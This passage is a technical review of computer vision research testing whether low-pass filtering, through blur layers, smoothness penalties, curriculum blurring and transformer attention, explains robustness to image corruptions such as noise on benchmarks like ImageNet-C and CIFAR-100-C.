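Park and Kim started from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units in a network, runs it up to 50 times on the same image and averages the predictions. To get a similar benefit from fewer runs, they averaged neighbouring feature-map points as if these were separate predictions. Prob makes the points more like predictions by keeping their values between 0 and $\tau$, so that each value works like an unnormalised probability that a feature is present at that point. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with dropout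 and smoothing needed two runs to match the negative log-likelihood (a loss that penalises confident mistakes) of 50 runs with dropout alone.

The analogy requires neighbouring points to agree. Park and Kim argue that a convolution correlates its outputs even when its inputs are independent, because adjacent outputs share inputs. For a three-weight kernel and independent inputs of variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance of adjacent outputs is $\sigma^2(w_1w_2 + w_2w_3)$, which can be negative. For the differencing filter (½, −½), the covariance is −¼$\sigma^2$, so adjacent outputs tend to have opposite signs, and averaging them cancels the feature along with the noise.

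They name three properties that an ensemble should have and look for each of them in smoothed networks.

First, smoothing lowers the variance of feature maps. In a ResNet-50 with dropout on CIFAR-100, the variation of the feature map between runs grew at almost every layer, but with smoothing it dropped sharply at the end of each stage. The variation between positions within a single run followed a similar pattern.

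Ensembles should also filter out high frequencies. Dropout added noise at frequencies above about 0.3π to the output of the first stage of an ImageNet ResNet-50, and smoothing removed it. The general proof uses the theorem about softmax matrices, so its limits apply too.

Finally, an ensemble should flatten the loss landscape. Park and Kim define the expected sharpness as the average rise in loss when a random change of weights makes it worse, and show that this is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. For an average over $N$ predictions,

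$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{L}) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2}{N\mu^2|\mathcal{D}|}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2$ is the variance of one prediction, $\mu$ is the average confidence and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of training examples. Averaging four predictions would therefore halve the sharpness. They also measured the curvature of the loss through the largest eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Smoothing lowered these eigenvalues and removed the extreme ones in a ResNet-18 with dropout.

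Only the loss landscape can help separate the ensemble explanation from the low-pass one, because any averaging filter reduces the variance of a feature map and weakens its high frequencies, whatever it does for training. The derivation for the loss concerns random predictions, but an ordinary network without dropout makes the same prediction every time. Park and Kim extend the argument to random variation in the data, and they report similar flattening of the loss landscape in networks without dropout.

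### Accuracy on clean images

Spatial smoothing improved accuracy in every network that Park and Kim tested without dropout. The table gives accuracy in percent for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

| Network | Dataset | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 67.6 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 77.9 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
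| ResNeXt-50 | CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet | 77.7 | 78.0 |

VGG-19, a deep network that is hard to train because it has no shortcuts, gained most. ResNeXt, which already combines parallel paths inside each block, gained little. Both results fit the ensemble explanation, and so does the training loss. With dropout, smoothing lowered the NLL of ResNet-18 on its training images from 0.0220 to 0.0194. A regulariser would normally make the training data harder to fit, so this drop is evidence against Zhang's suggestion that blur helps by regularising the network.

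ResNet-50 gains 0.9 points on ImageNet. Zhang's blurs gave 0.65 to 0.88 points without the tanh, so limiting feature values with the tanh made little visible difference there.

Accuracy did not keep improving as the blur got stronger. The next table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy for networks with dropout. In the first row, the kernel has length 1 and does no blurring, so only the limit on feature values remains.

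| Blur kernel | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | 69.8 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| [1, 1] | 71.4 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| [1, 2, 1] | 72.7 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 72.0 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 79.4 |

The best kernel depends on the network, but the longest kernel is never the best, and for ResNet-50 it is no better than no blur. We would expect this if blurring has a benefit but also removes detail, but the benefit could be either cleaner features or easier training.

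Park and Kim also tried a single smoothing layer at different depths of ResNet-18. It helped most after the third stage and least after the fourth. They point out that the fourth stage already ends in a global average. Aliasing would also explain why smoothing helped least there, since no ordinary downsampling follows the fourth stage.

### Corruption and noise

Park and Kim tested corruption robustness with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the 15 corruption types to images of 32 × 32 pixels. Smoothing lowered both the mCE and a version of it based on NLL, whether the network ran once or many times. They plot these results but give no table of values. They report no ImageNet-C result in the paper or its appendices, so their layer cannot be compared directly with BlurPool or a transformer on that benchmark.

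Their ImageNet evidence comes from the frequency-band noise test and from adversarial attacks. In the noise test, smoothing made ResNet-50 more resistant to high-frequency noise. Smoothing also raised accuracy from 28.3% to 30.3% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, and from 7.5% to 9.0% under projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack with many steps. When they restricted the FGSM perturbations to one frequency band at a time, smoothing helped particularly at 0.3π and above. Accuracy on clean images rose by only 0.9 points, so general improvement probably explains some but not all of these gains.

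The noise and FGSM results are the paper's best evidence for the low-pass explanation, because filtering would mainly improve robustness to high-frequency perturbations, while better training alone would not obviously do so. These results provide little evidence about corruptions that alter low frequencies, such as fog and contrast.

Another experiment replaced the global average at the end of ResNet-18 and tested the network on CIFAR-100-C. A multi-layer classifier without global pooling was clearly less robust. But taking the maximum or median over all positions gave roughly the same accuracy on corrupted images as taking the average, which was better only in how well the network's confidence matched its accuracy. A maximum is not a low-pass filter, so averaging in the last layer cannot be essential to accuracy on corrupted images.

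### Whether blur alone is enough

Park and Kim trained networks with each part of the layer separately to find out which part is responsible for its effect. The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy with dropout. "Scaling" divides the feature map by 5 and applies a ReLU, with no blur and no upper limit.

| Added to each stage | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
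| Limit (tanh and ReLU) | 70.4 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| Blur | 72.4 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Limit and blur | 72.7 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| Scaling | 72.5 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 79.6 |

Blur alone accounts for 81 to 95% of the gain from the full layer, which seems to contradict the claim that Prob plays a key role. Park and Kim argue that these networks already end each stage with batch normalisation, which rescales the feature values, and a ReLU, which removes negative ones. On this view, the existing layers already perform most of Prob's function, so the added tanh adds little.

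They tested this with pre-activation networks, which apply batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after. Each stage therefore ends with raw convolution outputs, which can be negative and have no fixed scale. In a pre-activation VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, blur alone made the NLL worse, while Prob followed by blur improved it. They saw the same pattern in VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and with BlurPool.

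So a blur does not help everywhere, and its effect depends on the values it averages. Suppose a feature detector outputs 4 at one point and −4 at the next. Blurring first gives 0, and a later ReLU finds no feature. Applying the ReLU first gives 4 and 0, and the blur then gives 2, which preserves some evidence that the feature is present. This explains the result without referring to ensembles or the loss landscape.

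The position of the activation also doesn't determine the result in every network. Vasconcelos and colleagues blurred the raw outputs of ResNet-50's shortcut convolutions, which can be negative, and accuracy on ImageNet still rose. Their result might differ from that of the pre-activation VGG because they blurred at only a few layers, or because VGG has no shortcuts to carry unblurred features forward.

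More importantly, the pre-activation experiments measured performance on clean images. The low-pass account is consistent with blur harming clean accuracy, because blur can remove useful detail. The account would be in doubt if blur harmed clean accuracy in these networks and also failed to reduce the harm from high-frequency noise, but the pre-activation experiments did not test this.

The scaling row is harder to explain by filtering. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the relative strength of different frequencies, yet in VGG-16 and VGG-19 it worked about as well as the full layer or better. Adding a blur to the scaling raised VGG-16 from 72.5% to 72.9% and lowered VGG-19 from 72.5% to 72.3%. Most of the gain in clean accuracy in these networks seems to come from easier training. In the ResNets, blur did better than scaling, so it probably has a separate benefit.

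### Flatter loss without a blur

If a flatter loss landscape makes networks robust, flattening it without a blur should work too. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) compares ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which adjusts the weights to lower the highest loss among nearby weights. Across several training schedules, the SAM networks were consistently more accurate on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. SAM contains no spatial filter, so this supports the idea that corruption robustness can come from training alone. It doesn't show how much of a blur's benefit arises that way.

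To test whether the benefit of blur comes from the learned weights or from filtering at test time, an experimenter could train a network with blur and then test it without blur. Any benefit that remains must come from the learned weights. If the benefit disappears, it probably came from filtering at test time, though the weights may also have adapted to the blur. Gradually weakening the blur during training avoids this problem because the network has time to adjust.

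### Smoothing only during training

*Curriculum by Smoothing* (Sinha, Garg and Larochelle, 2020) places a Gaussian blur after every convolution and before the ReLU, though to improve accuracy and not to test the low-pass account. In ResNets, the blur starts with a standard deviation of 1, which is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, with two steps per epoch on ImageNet. After five epochs the standard deviation is about 0.35 and a neighbouring point gets less than 2% of the weight of the central one, so the filter has almost no effect for the rest of training or at test time.

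Shrinking the blur during training raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.9% to 71.0% for ResNet-18 and from 63.5% to 66.0% for VGG-16. On CIFAR-100, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 62.4% to 65.4%, whereas keeping the blur at full strength throughout training lowered it to 54.0%. This drop agrees with Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that blurring every convolution lowers accuracy.

Weak baselines may have inflated the gains. The unsmoothed ResNet-18 that Sinha and colleagues trained scored 62.4% on CIFAR-100, while Park and Kim's scored 77.9%. A method that stabilises early training has more room to help when standard training falls far short of the accuracy the network can reach.

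Sinha and colleagues report no results on a corruption benchmark. Their closest test used digit datasets that the network had not seen in training. A Wide-ResNet-50 trained on street-view house numbers scored 72.7% on handwritten digits without the curriculum and 74.3% with it. This test changed the type of image rather than adding noise, so it shows that temporary smoothing can improve the weights but not whether it protects against corruption. *Frequency Dropout* (2022) chooses the filters at random during training instead of weakening them on a schedule.

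In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) use a curriculum that starts with heavily blurred input images and sharpens them in stages over the first 20% of training. For ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the blur has a standard deviation of 8 pixels for one epoch, then 4, 2 and 1 pixels for 3, 5 and 11 epochs. The remaining 80 epochs use mostly sharp images. At best, the curriculum lowered average corruption error by 4.43% on ImageNet-100-C and by 8.30% on CIFAR-10-C, and it made the networks slightly less accurate on clean images. They also report better results than the curriculum of Sinha and colleagues.

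Raj and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning broad shapes before fine detail. But their method also keeps showing the network some blurred images until the end of training, so that it does not forget what it has learned. By their formula, 20% of the images in the last 80 epochs are blurred. This continued exposure to blur could directly help with the four blur corruptions, so it is a possible cause of the improvement separate from the order of training.

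### Penalising rough feature maps

Instead of filtering a feature map, training can push the network to produce a smooth one. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, add a penalty on total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values:

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(p,q)} \lvert x_p - x_q \rvert$$

The sum runs over every pair $(p, q)$ of horizontally or vertically adjacent positions. They apply the penalty to the output of the first convolution, multiply it by 0.00001 and add it to the usual classification loss. At test time the network runs normally.

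A blur softens edges, whereas the total variation penalty discourages rapid oscillation without rewarding the network for softening them. The row 6 4 6 4 6 4 6 4 has a total variation of 14, because it changes by 2 seven times. The sharp edge in 0 0 0 8 8 8 has a total variation of 8, and so does its blurred version, 0 0 4 8 8.

Saikia and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with ImageNet-100. The corruption column in the table is the raw error averaged over the 15 corruption types, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. "Noise and blur training" means a final period of training on images with Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur.

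| Training | Clean error (%) | Average error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.2 | 49.9 |
| AugMix | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| AugMix and penalty | 14.8 | 35.9 |
| AugMix, then noise and blur training | 13.2 | 32.5 |
| AugMix and penalty, then noise and blur training | 16.0 | 31.5 |

The penalty cut corruption error by 5.0 points but raised clean error by 3.0, so general improvement cannot explain the gain. The pattern across corruption types also fits the low-pass account fairly well. Errors fell on the noise types and rose on fog, brightness and contrast. They also fell on blur, which has no high-frequency noise to remove, and this suggests that the network came to depend less on fine detail.

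Training time is a confound, because the networks with the penalty took longer to converge and trained for 150 epochs, while those with AugMix alone trained for 75. Training on noisy and blurred images helped more than the penalty and reduced clean accuracy less. Adding the penalty to that training lowered corruption error by only one more point.

The benefit was greatest when the penalty applied to the first convolution, and it faded in deeper layers. Park and Kim found the opposite order for clean performance, with smoothing more useful after the third stage than after earlier ones. The two results are compatible if smoothing near the input limits how much pixel noise enters the network, while smoothing deeper layers steadies features and makes training easier. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies used different tasks and methods.

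For the full ImageNet-C benchmark, Saikia and colleagues averaged the predictions of pairs of ResNet-50 networks. The cleanest comparison is between two pairs trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through altered image-processing networks. In one of these pairs, one network also had the smoothness penalty. The values below are average CEs, normalised by AlexNet's errors as usual.

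| Corruption group | Pair without penalty | Pair with one penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 42.3 | 40.0 |
| Blur | 55.3 | 52.0 |
| Weather | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| Digital | 53.8 | 51.3 |
| mCE | 51.9 | 49.7 |

The penalty lowered the mCE by 2.2 points, and noise accounts for only about a fifth of that. The CE did not change for fog and contrast, but fell by 6 points for glass blur and by 4 points each for pixelation and elastic distortion. Smoothness again helped where fine detail was damaged or misplaced, not just where noise had been added. Heavy augmentation had already reduced the noise CEs, as it had in the blurred ResNet-50 of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

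The pair reached an mCE of 47.9 with the penalty, extra noise and blur training for one network, and extra contrast training for the other. Smoothness, several kinds of augmentation and the averaging of two networks all contributed to that score. The network with the penalty and the noise and blur training scored 52.6 alone, against 53.6 for a network with neither, but its clean error was 2.2 points higher.

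*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with a regulariser that encourages low-frequency activations. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose by only 0.3 points, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The method was particularly effective against blur corruptions, consistent with the gains on blur that Saikia and colleagues found.

### Averaging in the first layers

Recent work also supports the idea that early filtering protects against pixel noise. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) trained versions of ResNet-50 on five smaller datasets and found that larger kernels in the first layer improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. They prove that, for low-pass kernels, the noise energy after the first layer falls with the square of the kernel size, so doubling the kernel size leaves about a quarter of the noise energy.

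They also replaced the max-pooling near the start of the network, with these results on noisy test images:

| Dataset | Max-pooling | Keep one point, discard the rest | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

Average pooling was best on all five datasets, although the margin on birds was smaller than the variation between training runs. Max-pooling handles noise badly because it picks values that the noise has pushed up. If nine points have the same true value and independent noise of variance 1, their maximum is too high by about 1.5 on average and has a mean squared error of about 2.6, compared with 0.11 for their average.

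This result directly supports the premise that low-pass filtering protects against corruption, but only for Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy only on noisy images, so part of the difference could come from one network being a better classifier overall. Average pooling also reduces both aliasing and noise, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with fixed 3 × 3 mean, median and Gaussian filters on feature maps to improve saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a network's decision. The median filter would be a useful addition to corruption experiments because it can discard a single stray value, whereas a mean only dilutes it. The natural test would be impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

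## Experiments that change the filtering inside vision transformers

Adding blur to a CNN changes how it trains as well as what it filters, so experiments on CNNs cannot show how much attention's own filtering matters. Changing the filtering inside a transformer tests this more directly. If low-pass filtering by attention causes the robustness, weakening that filtering should raise corruption error, and replacing attention with plain averaging should preserve most of the robustness. Corruption results are scarce because most researchers who ran such experiments were trying to improve accuracy on clean images.

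### An extra filter after attention

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer*, argue that ViTs suffer from aliasing too, because cutting an image into patches samples it coarsely. Their Aliasing Reduction Module (ARM) smooths the output of a self-attention layer. It puts the tokens back on their image grid, filters each channel with a small kernel and applies batch normalisation, all before the shortcut adds the layer's input. The kernel for channel $i$ is

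$$F_i = \sum_{j} \Phi_j D_j$$

where the $D_j$ are eight fixed 3 × 3 filters and a small convolution predicts the coefficients $\Phi_j$ from the feature map. Most of the filters are Gaussian blurs of different widths and orientations. A few are differences of two Gaussians, which respond to edges, so the module is not purely low-pass.

Swin-T, the smallest standard Swin, has 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet. A fixed Gaussian blur raised this to 81.5%, and the filter bank to 82.0%. Without the batch normalisation, the filter bank reached 81.7%, so 0.3 points of its gain came from a component that does no spatial filtering.

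The position of the module mattered more than the type of filter:

| Position of the module | DeiT-S accuracy (%) | Swin-T accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| After the patch embedding | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| After attention, before the shortcut | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| After the shortcut | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| After Swin's downsampling layers | – | 79.5 |

Accuracy also depended on how many of Swin-T's four stages were filtered. Filtering only the first gave the 82.0%, while filtering all four gave 81.3%, almost the same as no filter. These tests measured clean accuracy, so they don't show whether a filter after the shortcut would reduce the harm from noise.

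Qian and colleagues tested the best version on ImageNet-C, where it lowered Swin-T's mCE from 60.7 to 59.8. By the conversion from Zhang's data, that 0.9-point drop equals about 0.7 points of raw error. Clean error fell by 0.8 points, so better overall classification could explain the whole improvement.

The pattern across corruption types doesn't suggest noise removal either. CE fell by an average of 0.7 points on noise, 1.4 on blur, 1.3 on digital corruptions and 0.1 on weather, which includes a 4.3-point rise on frost. Noise accounts for 17% of the total improvement, slightly less than its 20% share of the score.

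Qian and colleagues also report that Swin-T handles pixelation and JPEG compression worse than Zhang's blurred ResNet-50. Their comparison seems to mix units, since the ResNet values match Zhang's raw errors, while the Swin values average to the normalised mCE. On the same scale, Swin-T does better on both corruptions, with CEs of 67 and 64, compared with about 75 and 73 for the blurred ResNet.

One possible reason an extra filter helps, even though attention already filters, is that early attention layers don't smooth much. Park and Kim found that these layers raise high-frequency amplitude, and the extra filter worked best in the first stage. Attention also averages over similar patches, wherever they are, so its output can still vary sharply between neighbours. A small spatial filter removes that variation.

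The gain might also have little to do with noise. When Qian and colleagues trained Swin-T for 100 epochs on 10% of ImageNet, ARM raised accuracy from 42.6% to 45.8%. With half of ImageNet, the gain was only 1.3 points. A built-in tendency to treat neighbouring patches alike would be most useful when the network has little data to learn it from.

The filter position that gives the best accuracy is poorly suited to removing image noise, because the shortcut carries the noise past the filter. Filtering after the shortcut avoids this, but it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in DeiT-S and 1.4 in Swin-T.

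### Averaging before attention

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, tested a purer low-pass filter, average pooling. They inserted it before each attention layer of FAN-B-Hybrid, a transformer designed for robustness, and compared it with learned convolutions and an adaptive version called Token-aware Average Pooling (TAP). TAP averages each token with neighbours at several spacings, and a small predictor sets the mixture for each token.

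| Added before attention | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.4 | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| 3 × 3 average pooling | 50.4 | 83.6 | 45.6 |
| 5 × 5 average pooling | 50.4 | 82.7 | 45.5 |
| 3 × 3 convolution | 79.4 | 84.0 | 45.9 |
| 5 × 5 convolution | 130.7 | 84.4 | 45.8 |
| TAP | 50.7 | 84.3 | 44.9 |

Fixed pooling adds no parameters, and it lowered mCE while reducing accuracy on clean images. A general improvement in the network can't explain the lower mCE, so the result supports the protection premise. But mCE fell by only half a point, which could come from variation between training runs. Widening the pooling from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 lowered mCE by only another 0.1 points and greatly reduced clean accuracy.

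Another result in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the low-pass account. Guo and colleagues found that attention in several transformers concentrates on a few tokens, that most output tokens attend to the same ones, and that Gaussian noise can completely change which tokens these are. They call this token overfocusing.

Overfocused attention can be a strong low-pass filter without reducing noise. Suppose four tokens have values 1, 3, 1, 3 and every token puts all its weight on the second. The output is 3, 3, 3, 3, which contains only the zero frequency. But any noise in the second token appears at all four positions at full strength, because the attention hasn't averaged it with independent noise from the other tokens.

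Guo and colleagues discourage this pattern with an Attention Diversification Loss (ADL). For a layer with $N$ tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\hat{A}_i, \bar{A})$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is token $i$'s row of attention weights with very small values set to zero, and $\bar{A}$ is the average of these rows. The loss is highest when all rows are identical, which is also when attention removes all variation between tokens. Minimising it therefore pushes attention away from complete smoothing.

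If smoothing caused the robustness, ADL should have raised corruption error. Instead, it lowered the mCE of FAN-B-Hybrid from 46.1 to 44.4, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.0%. In RVT-B, another robust transformer, mCE fell from 46.8 to 45.2 and accuracy stayed at 82.6%. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the loss adds no parameters and the models used the same training schedule and augmentation as the baselines. It still isn't a direct test of filtering, because ADL may also spread attention over more tokens, which would average out more noise. Measuring the feature-map spectra with and without ADL would show how much the smoothing changed.

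### Restoring the high frequencies

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, which contains the theorem about softmax matrices, also proposes two ways to counteract the filtering. The first, AttnScale, splits an attention matrix $A$ into the uniform average and a remainder, then rescales the remainder:

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T + (1+\omega)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\right)$$

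Here $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ is a matrix of ones, and each head in each layer learns its own $\omega$, starting from 0. Take two tokens with values 1 and 3, each with weight 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the other. Ordinary attention outputs 1.6 and 2.4, shrinking the difference between the tokens from 2 to 0.8. With $\omega = 1$ the outputs are 1.2 and 2.8, and with $\omega = 1.5$ they equal the original values. An $\omega$ above 1.5 amplifies the difference by giving the other token a negative weight, which a softmax cannot produce.

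The second method, FeatScale, leaves the attention weights alone and rescales the output of the attention layer:

$$X' = DC[Y]\,(\text{diag}(s) + I) + HC[Y]\,(\text{diag}(t) + I)$$

$Y$ is the output, $DC[Y]$ is its mean over tokens, and $HC[Y]$ is the rest. The vectors $s$ and $t$ each hold one learned number per channel, all starting from 0. If $t$ is larger than $s$ in a channel, that channel's variation between tokens grows relative to its mean. Like the theorem, both methods treat everything except the mean as high frequency.

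AttnScale raised the accuracy of a 12-layer DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7%, and FeatScale raised it to 80.9%. In a 24-layer DeiT-S, AttnScale raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.1%, and FeatScale raised it to 81.3%. But the 80.5% baseline was Wang and colleagues' own reproduction. Measured against the previously reported 81.0%, the gains would be 0.1 and 0.3 points. Swin-S gained 0.4 points with AttnScale and 0.5 with FeatScale.

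AttnScale adds fewer than 100 parameters to the 12-layer model, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the gain. Clean accuracy is weak evidence of what filtering does, because Qian and colleagues' extra smoothing also raised DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7%, the same improvement as AttnScale's. Both changes can help if early layers smooth too little and deep layers too much, or if they make the network easier to train.

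Wang and colleagues evaluated their methods on ordinary ImageNet images, so their results don't show whether restoring high frequencies reduces robustness. AttnScale could be used to test this by training several copies of DeiT-S with the same recipe, fixing $\omega$ at a different value in each, and comparing their CEs on the noise corruptions. If attention's filtering protects against noise, noise CE should rise more with $\omega$ than clean error does.

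The more recent *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* adds an inverted filter to attention and mixes the two filters differently at each location, so edges can keep more detail than smooth areas. It targets tasks such as segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, rather than corruption robustness.

*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) studies models that combine images with text, and links longer prompts to greater robustness. The attention from text to image patches depends on the prompt, so changing the words changes the filter without any retraining. The paper uses only the attention spectrum to predict how much a model's answers will change when the image does. It finds most of the filter's mass in middle frequency bands, which doesn't fit simple low-pass filtering. However, a ViT's attention is between image patches, not from text to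 patches.

### Adversarial training on high frequencies

HAT tests whether a transformer can use high frequencies better without becoming more fragile. It comes from Bai, Yuan and colleagues, whose *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* also supplied the filtered-image comparison of ViT-B and ResNet. HAT leaves the architecture alone and trains the network on adversarially altered images alongside the clean ones. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the objective is

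$$L(x, y) + \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\big[\alpha L(x+\delta, y) + \beta L_{kl}(x+\delta, x)\big]$$

$L$ is the usual classification loss, and $L_{kl}$ penalises differences between the predictions for the altered and the clean image. Training uses three gradient steps to search for the most harmful perturbation $\delta$, which may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 2/255$. The weights are $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The first 200 epochs use these perturbations, and the remaining 100 use clean images only.

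The first version filtered $\delta$ to keep only high frequencies, which raised ViT-B's accuracy from 82.0% to 83.0%, whereas low-frequency perturbations lowered it to 81.9%. The final version dropped the filter because adversarial perturbations already concentrate at high frequencies, and it reached 83.2%.

Unlike AttnScale, HAT has ImageNet-C results, and mCE fell in all eight transformers:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | With HAT | mCE | With HAT |
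|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 72.2 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.1 | 80.9 | 53.3 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | 82.0 | 83.2 | 46.4 | 42.2 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 82.0 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| Swin-S | 83.0 | 83.3 | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 84.0 | 51.7 | 46.9 |
| VOLO-D1 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 46.8 | 43.7 |
| VOLO-D5 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 41.8 | 38.4 |

The falls of 3.1 to 4.8 points correspond to roughly 2.5 to 3.8 points of raw error, much more than the gains on clean images. As the ViT-B result already suggested, a model can make better use of high frequencies without becoming less robust, because using a frequency band does not necessarily make a model easily disturbed in it. A low-pass filter, however, can make a model less sensitive to high-frequency disturbances only by reducing its use of high frequencies.

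HAT provides less evidence about attention itself, because Bai and colleagues left the softmax and the shortcuts unchanged. They changed only the training images and the amount of training computation, which rose about 2.3-fold. Longer training doesn't explain the accuracy gain, since ViT-B reached only 82.4% after 690 ordinary epochs. However, that control and the comparison between low- and high-frequency perturbations both measured clean accuracy, so we don't know which part of HAT lowers mCE. HAT also raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 79.8% to 80.2%, so its benefits aren't specific to transformers.

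Adversarial training can also create a low-pass filter outside the attention layers. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, after adversarial fine-tuning. The patch-embedding kernels had shifted towards low frequencies, and attention in the first block had become nearly the same for every image. The kernel shift fits the earlier suspicion that the patch embedding could produce a ViT's resistance to high-frequency noise, but ViTs trained without adversarial examples may learn different kernels.

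### Replacing attention

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, replaced attention with 3 × 3 average pooling. Their PoolFormer layer subtracts the input from the local average, so adding the shortcut gives roughly the plain average. PoolFormer-S24 (21 million parameters) reached 80.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S (22 million). In the smaller PoolFormer-S12, pooling gave 77.2%, a frozen random matrix with softmax-normalised rows gave 75.8%, and no mixing between positions gave 74.3%. Fixed averaging is evidently enough for good clean accuracy, although much of that accuracy comes from the rest of the network. PoolFormer also differs from DeiT in its finer 56 × 56 starting grid, which shrinks in stages, and its normalisation layer. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy, object detection and segmentation, so they did not test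 the prediction about corruption error. Their successor paper, *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022), reports robustness for networks that mix positions with convolution or with convolution and attention.

The closest corruption evidence comes from networks that replace attention with learned mixing matrices, whose weights can be negative. *CycleMLP* (2021) lists these CEs:

| Network | Mean CE on noise | mCE |
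|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.3 | 76.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6 | 78.8 |
| ResMLP-12 | 57.9 | 66.0 |
| DeiT-S | 46.8 | 54.6 |

Yu and colleagues report 76.6% accuracy for the 12-layer ResMLP, close to that of ResNet-50. Yet its mCE is 10.7 points lower, which closes almost half of the gap to DeiT-S, and about two thirds of the gap on noise. ResMLP has no softmax, so it isn't forced to average patches. MLP-Mixer mixes patches in a similar way and does no better than ResNet-50, so the mixing operation doesn't determine robustness by itself. These networks also differ in training recipe, which could account for much of the spread in their results.

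*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduces ConvNeXt, a modern, purely convolutional network without attention. It reports an mCE of 53.2 for ConvNeXt-T and 62.0 for Swin-T, which has almost the same number of parameters. The larger ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B score 46.8 and 54.4. Swin-T's score varies between papers, from 58.0 in the HAT experiments to 62.0 here, but even the lowest is 4.8 points worse than ConvNeXt-T's.

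## Whether blurred convolutional networks reach transformer corruption error

On ImageNet-C, blurred CNNs have much higher corruption error than transformers. Zhang's best blurred ResNet-50 has an mCE of 73.4 and the best one from Vasconcelos and colleagues has 64.9, while DeiT-S has 54.6. In the comparisons below, blur closes 8% to 15% of the gap to DeiT-S.

Those shares come from an indirect comparison. A direct test would train a ResNet-50, a blurred copy of it and a transformer of similar size with one recipe, and score all three on ImageNet-C. None of the work on blur described so far does this. The anti-aliasing papers compare only CNNs, and the papers that compare CNNs with transformers leave out blur. Qian and colleagues came closest when they noted that their unmodified Swin-T had an mCE 12.7 points lower than Zhang's blurred ResNet-50, but they took the ResNet's score from Zhang's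 paper instead of retraining it.

### The gap between published networks

The table lists AlexNet-normalised scores for networks of similar size trained only on ImageNet. For the networks from Vasconcelos and colleagues, "blurred" means with blur in all three places they tried.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Zhang) | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| The same, blurred | 77.0 | 73.4 |
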